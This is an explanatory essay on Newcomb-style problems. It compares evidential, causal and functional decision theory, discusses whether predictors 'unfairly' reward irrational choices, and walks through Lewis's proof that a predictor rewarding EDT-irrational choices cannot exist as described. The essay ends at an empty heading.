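# Newcomb-style problems that penalise rationality or reward inaccurate beliefs

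## Newcomb's problem and three ways to solve it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she cannot be sure of the outcome. One of its long-running questions is whether someone who reasons perfectly can reliably, and not just through bad luck, end up worse off than someone who reasons badly. Philosophers usually raise this question with Newcomb-style problems, in which a predictor forecasts what an agent will choose or believe and fixes a reward in advance based on that forecast. In the troubling versions, the large rewards consistently go to people whose choices or beliefs look irrational.

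Newcomb-style problems are named after William Newcomb, a Californian physicist. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard the original puzzle from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. In 1969 Nozick published the article that made it famous.

### The two boxes

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. If it expected her to one-box, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it expected her to two-box, it left that box empty. Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time. It can no longer change what is in the boxes, and the player knows all of this.

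| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% figure comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Nozick gave no percentage, and both boxes were opaque in his version, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out. These differences don't affect the argument.

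Many other details of the story are also inessential. Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prediction need not come before the choice. The problem requires only that nothing the player does now affects whether she gets the million, and that the process that decides this tends to match her choice. A computer running a copy of her could replace the mysterious being, and nobody has to form an opinion about her.

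People disagree about what to do, and they tend to find their own answer obvious. Nozick remarked that the people he asked were divided almost evenly. When Martin Gardner described the puzzle in *Scientific American*, his readers' letters favoured one box by about five to two, according to *Slate*. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* shows that about 31% of them accepted or leaned towards one box in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. A breakdown of the same poll, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives 39% for two boxes. It also shows that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

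### What the word "if" means in a decision

Some vocabulary comes first. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so that a person who thinks a coin is fair has credence 0.5 that it will land heads. The expected value of an act is the average of what it might pay, with each possible payment weighted by its probability. A teaching text, the University of Notre Dame's *Newcomb's problem*, uses a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $3 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $3 = $1. No single toss ever pays a dollar, but someone who took the bet all day would come out about a dollar ahead per toss. (Strictly, decision theorists average "utility", meaning how much the agent cares about an outcome, and not money. In what follows a dollar is worth the same to the player however many she has.)

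The coin bet is easy because accepting it doesn't affect the coin, but most decisions do affect the outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The student has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. To value each option properly, he needs the probability that he passes *if he chooses that option*.

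The three main theories of choice all tell the agent to maximise expected value, and they part company over that "if".

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theorists read the "if" as conditional probability. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

Suppose 1,000 people have played Newcomb's game, 500 of them took one box, and 495 of those found it full. The probability that a randomly chosen player took one box and found it full is 0.495, and the probability that she took one box is 0.5, so the probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. The calculation doesn't involve causation, so the result would be the same whether the choice caused the box to be full, the contents of the box influenced the choice, or something else caused both.

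Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news. Its formula for the value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where u(A and S) is what the act pays in state S, and Σ means adding up over all the states. For Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor this gives:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

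Of 100 one-boxers, 99 get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing. Of 100 two-boxers, 99 get $1,000 and one, whom the predictor misjudged, gets $1,001,000. An evidential decision theorist compares the two groups' payouts and takes one box.

The predictor does not have to be anything like this good. Write *a* for its accuracy, and suppose it is equally accurate about both kinds of player. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*a*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − *a*) + 1,000 × *a*, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*. One-boxing comes out ahead when

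1,000,000*a* > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*, that is, when *a* > 0.5005

| Accuracy of the predictor | Value of one-boxing under EDT | Value of two-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

So a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough. Lewis showed more generally that EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's average accuracy over the two choices exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, here 0.001. Because only the average matters, the predictor can be much less accurate about one choice than the other. For example, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for nearly everybody might be right about 95% of one-boxers but only 10% of two-boxers. Its average accuracy is 52.5%,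 and EDT still favours one-boxing, with an expected $950,000 against $901,000. The threshold rises if the thousand matters more to the player. If the thousand is worth a tenth as much to them as the million, the predictor's average accuracy must exceed 55%.

Lewis cared about the low threshold because it means the problem can arise in ordinary life. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms may each take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million only if the other declines the thousand. Each person's choice roughly predicts the other's because they are somewhat similar people in the same position. Some philosophers had wanted to draw no lessons from what Lewis called "goofball cases", and he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are depressingly common.

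If the player is already certain that she will take both boxes, then P(one box) is zero. The denominator of the fraction above is then also zero, so the value of one-boxing under EDT is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such a player two-boxes. EDT therefore gives the verdict in the table only to a player who has not yet made up her mind.

### Causal decision theory

To its critics EDT confuses making something happen with finding out that it has happened. One-boxing is excellent evidence of a full box, but it puts no money there. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The theory has several formulations. Lewis's is the easiest to apply here:

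U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is what he called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The formula differs from the evidential one because it uses P(K) rather than P(K | A). The agent may be unsure which K is true, but her act cannot affect that, so she uses the same probabilities whichever act she is considering.

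In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, "the opaque box is full whatever I do" and "it is empty whatever I do". Call the player's credence in the full box *p*. Then:

U(one box) = *p* × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for any *p*. A player who is 99% sure the box is full compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing. If she is 99% sure it is empty, as a known follower of CDT ought to be, she compares $10,000 with $11,000. EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, but CDT compares that figure with what she would get by one-boxing with the contents of her box unchanged, rather than with what other people get by one-boxing when their boxes are more likely to be full.

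The conclusion requires no probabilities. In each column of the payoff table, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it pays at least as well in every state and better in some, and it seems hard to object to choosing a dominant act.

The lazy student used the same form of argument, and he was wrong. The University of Notre Dame text therefore restricts the dominance rule to cases where the states are causally independent of the choice. This rules out the student's argument, because whether he passes depends on whether he studies, but it allows the player's, because her choice does not affect what is in the opaque box. If her choice could cause the box to have been filled in the past, causal decision theorists would take one box too.

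Some philosophers think that a *perfect* predictor would make one-boxing the right choice, because the player would then be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Weirich, following Howard Sobel, replies that even a player certain of getting $1,000,000 would have left with $1,001,000 had she taken both boxes. The reply is consistent with causal decision theory, but to accept it, one-boxers must take seriously an outcome that the problem's description rules out. Readers who found two-boxing implausible when the predictor was 99% accurate are unlikely to find it more plausible when the predictor is perfect.

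The best case for CDT comes from a different example, devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries both makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The structure looks the same as in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can't control whether she gets the big prize and only decides whether to take a sure thousand. Under EDT she abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Most people find that silly, since abstaining has no effect on her arteries. Under CDT she smokes. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells worked out versions of EDT in which she smokes too, but agents who follow them also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

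### Functional decision theory

Many people want to smoke in the smoking lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a single rule that recommends both. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

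They illustrate this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336 the other will too, because they compute the same function. Similarly, when a predictor forecasts by modelling the player, her reasoning occurs both in her head and, more or less faithfully, in the predictor's model. When she asks what would happen if she took both boxes, she should imagine that reasoning ending in two-boxing in both places. The opaque box is therefore 99% likely to be full in the scenario where she takes one box and 99% likely to be empty in the scenario where she takes both. The two options are worth $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT.

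The lesion gets different treatment because it contains no model of anybody's reasoning. It is only correlated with smoking, just as two calculators might both happen to be pink, though painting one green would not change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist should accept, since it relies on her own reasoning. She would take an offer to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor studies her, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would decline an offer to bind herself not to smoke, because that would do nothing for her health.

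An FDT agent won't take the extra thousand at the last moment, even though she knows she is the one-boxing kind and so is nearly sure that the box is full. To evaluate that option, she has to suppose that her decision procedure leads her to take the money, and in that supposition the predictor has foreseen this and left the box empty.

The formal statement borrows a device from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his notation do(X = x) means setting X to the value x by hand and then recalculating only those things that depend on X. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the three theories side by side in this notation. Write E for expected value, U for what the agent gets, D for her decision, R for the rule that produces the decision, and O for whatever she has observed. The agent picks the option with the highest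 value of:

EDT: E[ U | D = d, O ]

CDT: E[ U | do(D = d), O ]

FDT: E[ U | do(R = r) ]

Under EDT she treats her decision as evidence. Under CDT she sets the decision by hand, which cuts its link to the prediction. Under FDT she sets the rule, and the prediction changes too because it depends on the rule. Here "depends" has to include logical dependence, as in the calculator example, as well as ordinary causation.

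The FDT line also has no O in it, which matters when the player can see what the boxes contain. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. A player who sees the million takes both boxes under CDT, and also under EDT, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what the boxes contain. Under FDT she still leaves the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this on the ground that players who follow that rule nearly always see a full box, while the rest nearly always see an empty one. Many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject the theory.

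Another problem for FDT is that it requires agents to consider what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different output. If the procedure actually leads to one-boxing, supposing that it leads to two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a general method for working out which facts depend on a procedure's output, and they take the map of those dependencies as given. The map is easy to draw for Newcomb's problem, but in messier cases two followers of FDT could draw it differently and make different choices.

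### Three things "rational" can mean

Both sides accept the arithmetic. One-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers, yet every player, including one-boxers, would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one from the same pair. The first figure compares different people facing different boxes, while the second compares one person's options with a single pair of boxes. The dispute is over which comparison should guide a choice. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, observes that the "expected return" of an option, as people usually calculate it here, is its value under EDT, so an argument that starts from expected returns has assumed its conclusion.

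The word "rational" is similarly ambiguous. Sometimes it means following the correct rule of choice. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis distinguished two versions of this, calling an act V-rational if it maximises the evidential quantity V and U-rational if it maximises the causal quantity U. He was a two-boxer and considered U-rationality the genuine kind. Sometimes "rational" means holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and some writers tie it to doing well. In Read the Sequences' *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky starts from the claim that "Rational agents should WIN" and explains that he uses "rationality" as a label for whatever he believes to be the winning way.

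In ordinary life, accurate beliefs, rational choices and good outcomes go together often enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. A gambler with sensible beliefs about a coin and a sensible betting rule will usually finish ahead of one without them. Newcomb's problem separates rational choices from good outcomes only if CDT is correct. If EDT or FDT is correct, the people who choose rationally also get rich, and the problem penalises only mistaken choices. Both kinds of player have accurate beliefs. The habitual one-boxer thinks the opaque box is almost certainly full, the habitual two-boxer thinks it is almost certainly empty, and each is right 99 times in 100.

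Other problems concern belief. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on what its author calls "beneficial irrationality", describes a case in which someone is rewarded each time they honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument.

A person can get that reward only by holding inaccurate beliefs, whichever theory of choice is correct. The reward might be money or true beliefs about other things. If it is true beliefs, it is harder to say what the person has lost.

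Anyone told that a new problem of this sort shows that rational agents lose can work through some questions. Their order matters because an early answer sometimes makes the later ones pointless.

1. What does the reward depend on? It may be the choice the predictor foresees, the reasoning behind the choice, a belief, or a trait such as eye colour over which the agent has no say.
2. Can the problem exist as described? Some stories contradict themselves, and others give the agent beliefs that do not match what happens to agents who face the problem.
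3. Do the larger winnings show better reasoning, or did the winners just have better boxes in front of them?
4. Is the verdict about a single choice, or about the disposition to choose that way? It can pay to be a certain kind of person even if what such a person does is a mistake.
5. If the reward is for a belief, does it come in money or in accuracy, and should the agent accept it?
6. How does the same way of deciding fare in other problems? Anyone can invent one case that favours a given rule.

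## Finding what the predictor rewards

Any story in which irrational people get rich must contain some rule for who gets paid, though the rule may be unstated. We can find it by changing one thing about the agent, keeping everything else the same, and working out whether her payoff would have been different.

It isn't enough to look at who has done well in the past, as the smoking lesion case shows. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. With $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for escaping cancer, the average payoffs are:

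| | Has the lesion | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Abstains | $10,000 | $990,000 |

Abstainers as a group do far better than smokers because fewer of them have the lesion. But removing the lesion from a smoker would raise her average payoff by $980,000, while persuading her to abstain would lower it by $1,000. The large prize depends on whether she has the lesion, and abstaining is only correlated with not having it.

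We can do the same with a player in Newcomb's problem. If she switches at the last moment in a way the predictor did not foresee, her payoff changes by $1,000. If she had been going to make the other choice all along, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen that and filled the opaque box differently. So the $1 million depends on the choice she was going to make before any last-moment switch.

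### Genes, reasoning, beliefs, dispositions and choices

Some rewards don't depend on how people think. In his Read the Sequences essay, Yudkowsky imagines a superbeing that pays only people with a particular gene, whatever they choose. People without the gene may envy those who have it, but they haven't made a mistake.

He also imagines a being that pays people only if they use a particular reasoning procedure. A person must describe her options in English, sort the descriptions alphabetically and choose the last one. Someone who picks the same option because she likes it gets nothing.

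In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose ability to reason is above some minimal standard. He uses this example against Yudkowsky's advice to look first at which agents leave with the most money, and only then work out what counts as reasonable. In the demon's world, that advice would lead us to conclude that bad reasoning is reasonable.

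One reader replied to Chappell that the demon's victims aren't suffering for anything they did. The demon never looks at a choice, so the example can't show that a rational choice loses. It does show that being irrational can leave someone better off, which is all Chappell needed against the advice as Yudkowsky worded it. But it doesn't count against any particular theory of choice. If the victim hears about the scan in time and can dull her wits, then under EDT, CDT and FDT alike, she should.

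In Chappell's other example, the reward depends on honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. A person who recites the conclusion without believing it gets nothing, so she can't earn the reward through behaviour alone.

A reward can also depend on a disposition the agent never exercises. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The recipients don't have to face the problem, and most may never do so.

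In Newcomb's problem itself, the predictor also has to study a tendency, since the choice hasn't happened yet. But here the player then makes the choice that the predictor was forecasting, so this report classifies the problem as one in which the reward depends on the choice. Whether it can be rational to acquire a tendency and irrational to act on it is a separate question, on which the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit disagreed.

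### The substitution test

A quick way to check whether the predictor rewards choices or something else is to replace the agent with someone who makes the same choices in the problem for different reasons. The replacement may also differ in her genes, her beliefs and what she would do in other problems. If the payoff changes, it depends on something besides the choice.

A player who follows EDT takes only the opaque box. If we replace her with someone who lists "take both boxes" and "take only the opaque box" in alphabetical order and picks the last, the replacement makes the same choice. She also has the same 99% chance of finding a million dollars in the box, as long as the predictor can forecast her equally well. Replacing a two-boxer gives the same result, since a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes does no better or worse than someone who takes both because she grabs whatever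 is in reach.

Suppose the alphabet-loving being runs a game with the same two options. The alphabetiser and the follower of EDT both take only the opaque box, but only the alphabetiser gets paid. Since they made the same choice, the payment must have depended on how they reached it.

| What the reward depends on | A replacement who chooses the same | Does the payoff move? |
|---|---|---|
| A gene | Lacks the gene | Yes |
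| A reasoning procedure | Picks the same option without using the alphabet | Yes |
| A belief | Acts the same but doesn't believe the fallacious conclusion | Yes |
| A disposition | Would one-box in a Newcomb problem that she never faces | Yes |
| The choice | Takes only the opaque box for another reason | No |

Causal decision theorists sometimes complain that Newcomb's problem is rigged. They say that anyone can invent a predictor that rewards a silly rule, such as choosing alphabetically, and that this gives nobody a good reason to adopt the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the alphabetical rule, but reply that Newcomb's predictor is different because it rewards one-boxing regardless of how the player reaches that choice. The substitution test supports their reply.

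It does so only on an assumption about how the predictor works. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor needn't model anybody's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor just goes by nationality. Suppose it fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, and is right 80% of the time. An English one-boxer then finds nothing, but a Scottish one-boxer in her place would get the million. Nationality plays the role that the gene did in Yudkowsky's example, even though the predictor is trying to forecast choices and is fairly good at it. MacAskill concludes that FDT would recommend two-boxing against most predictors of this sort, so it fits poorly with the intuition in favour of one-boxing.

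Nozick's original version also fails the test in one case. He stipulated that if the predictor expects the player to decide by a random method, such as tossing a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. A player who takes one box because her coin came up heads therefore does worse than one who takes it after thinking. Someone could reply that tossing a coin is a third option, which the predictor penalises as it penalises two-boxing. Whether the version fails the test therefore depends on what we count as the player's choice, and a more serious form of this difficulty is discussed below.

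### Fair problems

Decision theorists who want to compare theories by how much their followers earn need a way to exclude the gene, the alphabet and the demon. They usually restrict the comparison to fair problems. A problem is fair if payoffs depend only on what agents choose or would choose in it, not on how they reach the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, since a theory shouldn't be blamed for bad information.

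They also insist that only behaviour "in the dilemma at hand" may count. Newcomb's Revenge, a case from the 2026 defence of FDT *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, shows why. The predictor offers the usual boxes but puts the million in for people who would two-box in the *ordinary* Newcomb problem. Leaving the thousand behind gains nothing here, so everyone takes it. Followers of CDT get $1,001,000 and followers of FDT get $1,000. But we can just as easily invent Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in the ordinary problem, and the payoffs are reversed. If we counted payments for behaviour elsewhere, we could make any theory look good or bad.

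However, the phrase "the dilemma at hand" is slightly vague. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge forecasts by simulating a player who follows FDT, and the simulated player knows that the real one may be facing the Revenge game. She can then answer "both boxes" to benefit the real player, who collects $1,001,000. FDT loses only if the predictor convinces the simulated player that she is in the ordinary problem.

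Read literally, the definition excludes the smoking lesion, because the outcome there depends on the lesion as well as on whether the agent smokes. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who use that case as evidence that EDT does badly. We can probably still make the comparison if we treat the lesion as bad luck that affects followers of every theory equally often. Followers of EDT then average exactly $1,000 less than followers of FDT, entirely because of their choices. If the lesion were more common among followers of one theory, the difference in average earnings would mostly reflect the difference in lesion rates.

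### Does Newcomb's predictor punish rational agents?

Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is plainly fair. In their words, the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They argue that even if an agent can't choose which decision procedure she runs, it would be odd to claim that she can't choose what she does. She only has to take one box predictably to get the million.

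A reader who commented on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* disagreed, arguing that the more useful option is the one that causes more good, which in Newcomb's problem is always two-boxing. On this view, the predictor punishes people for picking the more useful option, and so punishes those who choose by causal expected value.

The two sides describe the same act differently. One calls it "taking only the opaque box", which sounds like something anybody might do. The other calls it "taking the option that is causally worse by $1,000", which sounds like a lapse in reasoning, and paying people for it sounds perverse. Both descriptions fit the same act as long as the transparent box holds $1,000, so we can't tell from the standard problem which of them the predictor is responding to.

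To separate them, change what is in the transparent box. Suppose that it holds a bill for $1,000, which anyone who takes the box must pay. One-boxing is now causally better. Compare a predictor who fills the opaque box for expected one-boxers with another who fills it for people expected to take the causally worse option. If both forecast perfectly, a follower of CDT gets:

| Transparent box | Predictor pays for one-boxing | Predictor pays for the causally worse option |
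|---|---|---|
| Holds $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Holds a bill for $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Newcomb's predictor, as Nozick and later writers describe it, is the one in the middle column. It pays causal reasoners a large sum whenever their reasoning leads them to take one box. The predictor in the right-hand column penalises them for being causal reasoners, from one problem to the next.

The critic can still make the narrower claim that nobody can follow CDT and get the million in the standard problem. That is true, but it doesn't show that the problem is biased against CDT. Every rule has problems in which its followers do worse than other people because of what it tells them to do. Yudkowsky warns against treating people who stay away from cliffs as having an unfair advantage over people who jump off them.

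Someone who jumps off a cliff gets hurt because she jumps, whereas taking both boxes doesn't empty either of them. So the critic would do better to propose a stricter definition of fairness, on which rewards must depend on what agents have done and never on forecasts of what they will do. Newcomb's problem is unfair by that standard, but so is much of ordinary life. In *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, for example, an employer will hire someone only if he thinks she won't slack off, and he has to decide before she has done any work.

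The critic lists prisoner's dilemmas among the uncontroversially fair problems, but Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people is a Newcomb problem. If he is right, either that kind of prisoner's dilemma is unfair or Newcomb's problem is fair. To keep calling Newcomb's problem unfair and the listed problems fair, the critic would have to exclude prisoner's dilemmas in which one player's choice is evidence about the other's.

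Even if Newcomb's problem is fair, one-boxing may not be rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing the version with two transparent boxes, agrees that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million but still calls their choice irrational. A predictor can reward an irrational choice regardless of the reasoning behind it. The substitution test rules out only the claim that the predictor rewards irrational *reasoning*. Anyone who says that it rewards irrationality in Schwarz's sense must first show that two-boxing is rational, and Yudkowsky and Soares rightly object to using that as a premise against a theory that denies it.

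### Attempts at a formal definition

The simplest formal definition turns the substitution test into an equation. Write d(A) for the choice that agent A makes and U(A) for the payoff she can expect. A problem is fair if, for any two agents A and B,

d(A) = d(B) implies U(A) = U(B)

On this definition, a problem is fair if anyone who knows an agent's choice can work out the expected payoff without knowing anything else about the agent. Newcomb's problem is fair, because all one-boxers have the same expected payoff and so do all two-boxers. It is fair even if the predictor makes errors, as long as they are equally likely for everyone who makes the same choice. The problem in which the predictor goes by nationality is unfair, because Scottish and English one-boxers get different amounts.

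A harder case is a predictor who fills the opaque box for people who *endorse* one-boxing, whatever they do. Suppose Alice endorses one-boxing but misunderstands the instructions and takes both boxes, while Beth endorses two-boxing and takes both boxes. If the predictor identifies their views correctly, Alice gets $1,001,000 and Beth gets $1,000. The problem counts as unfair because they made the same choice, and most people would agree.

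But suppose that endorsing one-boxing means signing a statement before the predictor fills the box. Signing is an act, so each player now has two choices, and Alice and Beth made different ones. The problem becomes fair and very easy. Even a follower of CDT will sign, because her signature causes the predictor to put the money in, and she will then take both boxes. If endorsing one-boxing instead means sincerely believing that it is rational, she can't do so on request, and the predictor is rewarding a belief. The equation gives sensible answers in both versions, but only after we decide what counts as a choice.

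Yudkowsky and Soares found a case in which the equation gives the wrong answer. In their example, an agent named Fiona follows FDT, and someone keeps a copy of her and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the act, so the problem passes the equation's test. But Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. The problem also passes the substitution test, because a stranger who happens to act like Fiona gets the same punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with a causal decision theorist's result in a game where he must act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they have no general method for finding the matching game.

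Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build a problem case for any decision theory. A simple example in the same spirit uses two buttons. A machine works out which button theory T ultimately recommends in this game, then pays $50 to anyone who presses it and $100 to anyone who presses the other. If T gives a definite recommendation, its followers get $50, and anyone else who can work out what T recommends gets $100. The payoffs depend only on which button a person presses. A theory that permitted the better-paid choice without requiring it would not be enough because, as Skalse notes, following it would not ensure that an agent did as well as everyone else.

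One could try to exclude these games by letting the payoff rule refer to "whoever is playing" but not to a particular person or theory. This restriction would allow Newcomb's problem, since the predictor studies whoever turns up, and would exclude the games built around Fiona and theory T. But it would also exclude ordinary games against a particular opponent, whose way of thinking affects what the player gets.

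If we allow opponents again, we have to say which ones are acceptable. Suppose that Ann cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas only with blue-eyed people, and that Bob cooperates only with people he expects Ann to cooperate with. Brown-eyed people always do badly against Bob, even though he ignores eye colour and responds only to a forecast of Ann's choice, just as Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of a choice. To rule Bob out, the definition of fairness must require that opponents respond only to choices made in fair problems, which makes it circular. That might be tolerable if each step led to a simpler problem and the process eventually stopped, but nobody has shown that this can be guaranteed without also excluding games that seem fair.

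Yudkowsky and Soares say that they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. MacAskill thinks this is weak support for the theory when nobody can define the class of fair problems or explain why it is the one that matters. He adds that "expected utility" means something different in each theory, so defenders of each theory can claim that it does best in the standard cases by its own definition. The lack of a definition of fair problems is a serious gap in the claim that FDT does best in every fair problem. It matters much less for a verdict on a single case, because anyone can run the substitution test on Newcomb's problem without deciding what to say about Bob.

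## Checking that the problem can exist as described

Some stories about rewarded irrationality describe a game that nobody could run. Lewis discovered one in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, where Newcomb's predictor changes its policy. It used to leave a million for players it expected to take one box, which is the irrational choice under CDT. Now it will leave a million for players it expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If neither choice is irrational under EDT, it will leave nothing. It announces this policy, the players believe it, and its forecasts are as good as before.

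This looks like a mirror image of Newcomb's problem in which followers of EDT end up poor. Lewis proved that the game is impossible.

### Lewis's three cases

Let M be the proposition that the opaque box holds the million. Taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000, which is 0.001 of a million, so one-boxing is better under EDT exactly when

P(M | one box) > P(M | both boxes) + 0.001

The left side can be smaller than the right, equal to it or larger.

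If the left side is smaller, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for players it expects to take one box. Since the players trust its forecasts, P(M | one box) is close to 1 and P(M | both boxes) is close to 0. This makes the left side larger, which contradicts the assumption.

If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Both probabilities are then close to 0, and the extra $1,000 makes two-boxing better.

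If the left side is larger, two-boxing is irrational, and the predictor leaves the million for players it expects to take both boxes. P(M | one box) is then close to 0 and P(M | both boxes) is close to 1, so the left side is smaller.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the figures are:

| Choice assumed to be irrational under EDT | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice that turns out irrational |
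|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $11,000 | Both boxes |
| Neither | $0 | $1,000 | One box |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $991,000 | One box |

Each assumption leads to a different answer from the one it started with.

The tie is the most delicate case, because a difference of only $1,000 breaks it. The two choices could still tie if the player thought the predictor might leave $1 million by mistake, and thought this 0.1 percentage points more likely when she takes one box. But then the predictor would have no irrational choice to reward.

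A bad predictor could run the game, but it wouldn't reward irrationality. Suppose it is right 50.02% of the time and leaves the million only for people it expects to one-box. One-boxers get the million slightly more often, but they average $500,200 against $500,800 for two-boxers, so one-boxing is still irrational under EDT.

EDT avoids this problem because it already takes the reward into account. If a player knows that a choice is good evidence of a million, EDT counts that in the choice's favour, and a large enough reward makes the choice rational. The predictor can only get round this by hiding how it assigns the reward. For example, it could claim to be running the ordinary Newcomb game while secretly leaving the million for expected two-boxers. Followers of EDT would then take one box and find it empty, but only because the predictor had lied to them.

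Followers of CDT have no such protection, because taking both boxes causes them to have $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor announces. One-boxing therefore remains irrational under CDT even if the predictor tells everyone that it rewards one-boxing. As Lewis conceded on behalf of two-boxers, "We knew what to expect."

Lewis, a two-boxer, reported the result with regret. He had wanted both sides to accept the moral that Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew from Newcomb's problem, that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality. His proof showed that one-boxers can consistently reject this moral, but it doesn't show that EDT is correct. A causal decision theorist will say that EDT avoids the trap only by treating good news as a reason to act, which she thinks is a mistake.

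### A player who already knows what she will do

Lewis considered an objection from people who thought the new game was possible. They imagined a player who reasons that she will do whatever is rational under EDT, so the predictor has almost certainly left her no million. She concludes that she should take both boxes and at least get the thousand. If she is certain to take both, P(M | one box) is undefined. Lewis then can't insist that it is close to 1, so his first contradiction disappears.

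He replied that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do. If she is certain, EDT no longer distinguishes rational from irrational options for her, so the predictor has nothing to base a prediction on. If she isn't, she must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow. Lewis thought uncertainty about the standard was the most plausible, but then she can't start from the premise that she will do the rational thing.

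The proof holds again if the player has even slight doubt about what she will do. Suppose she gives herself one chance in a million of taking one box, and would still trust the forecast if she did. P(M | one box) is then 0.99, and one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. The objection applies only if she is completely certain of her choice, in which case she has nothing left to decide.

### Does the proof protect FDT?

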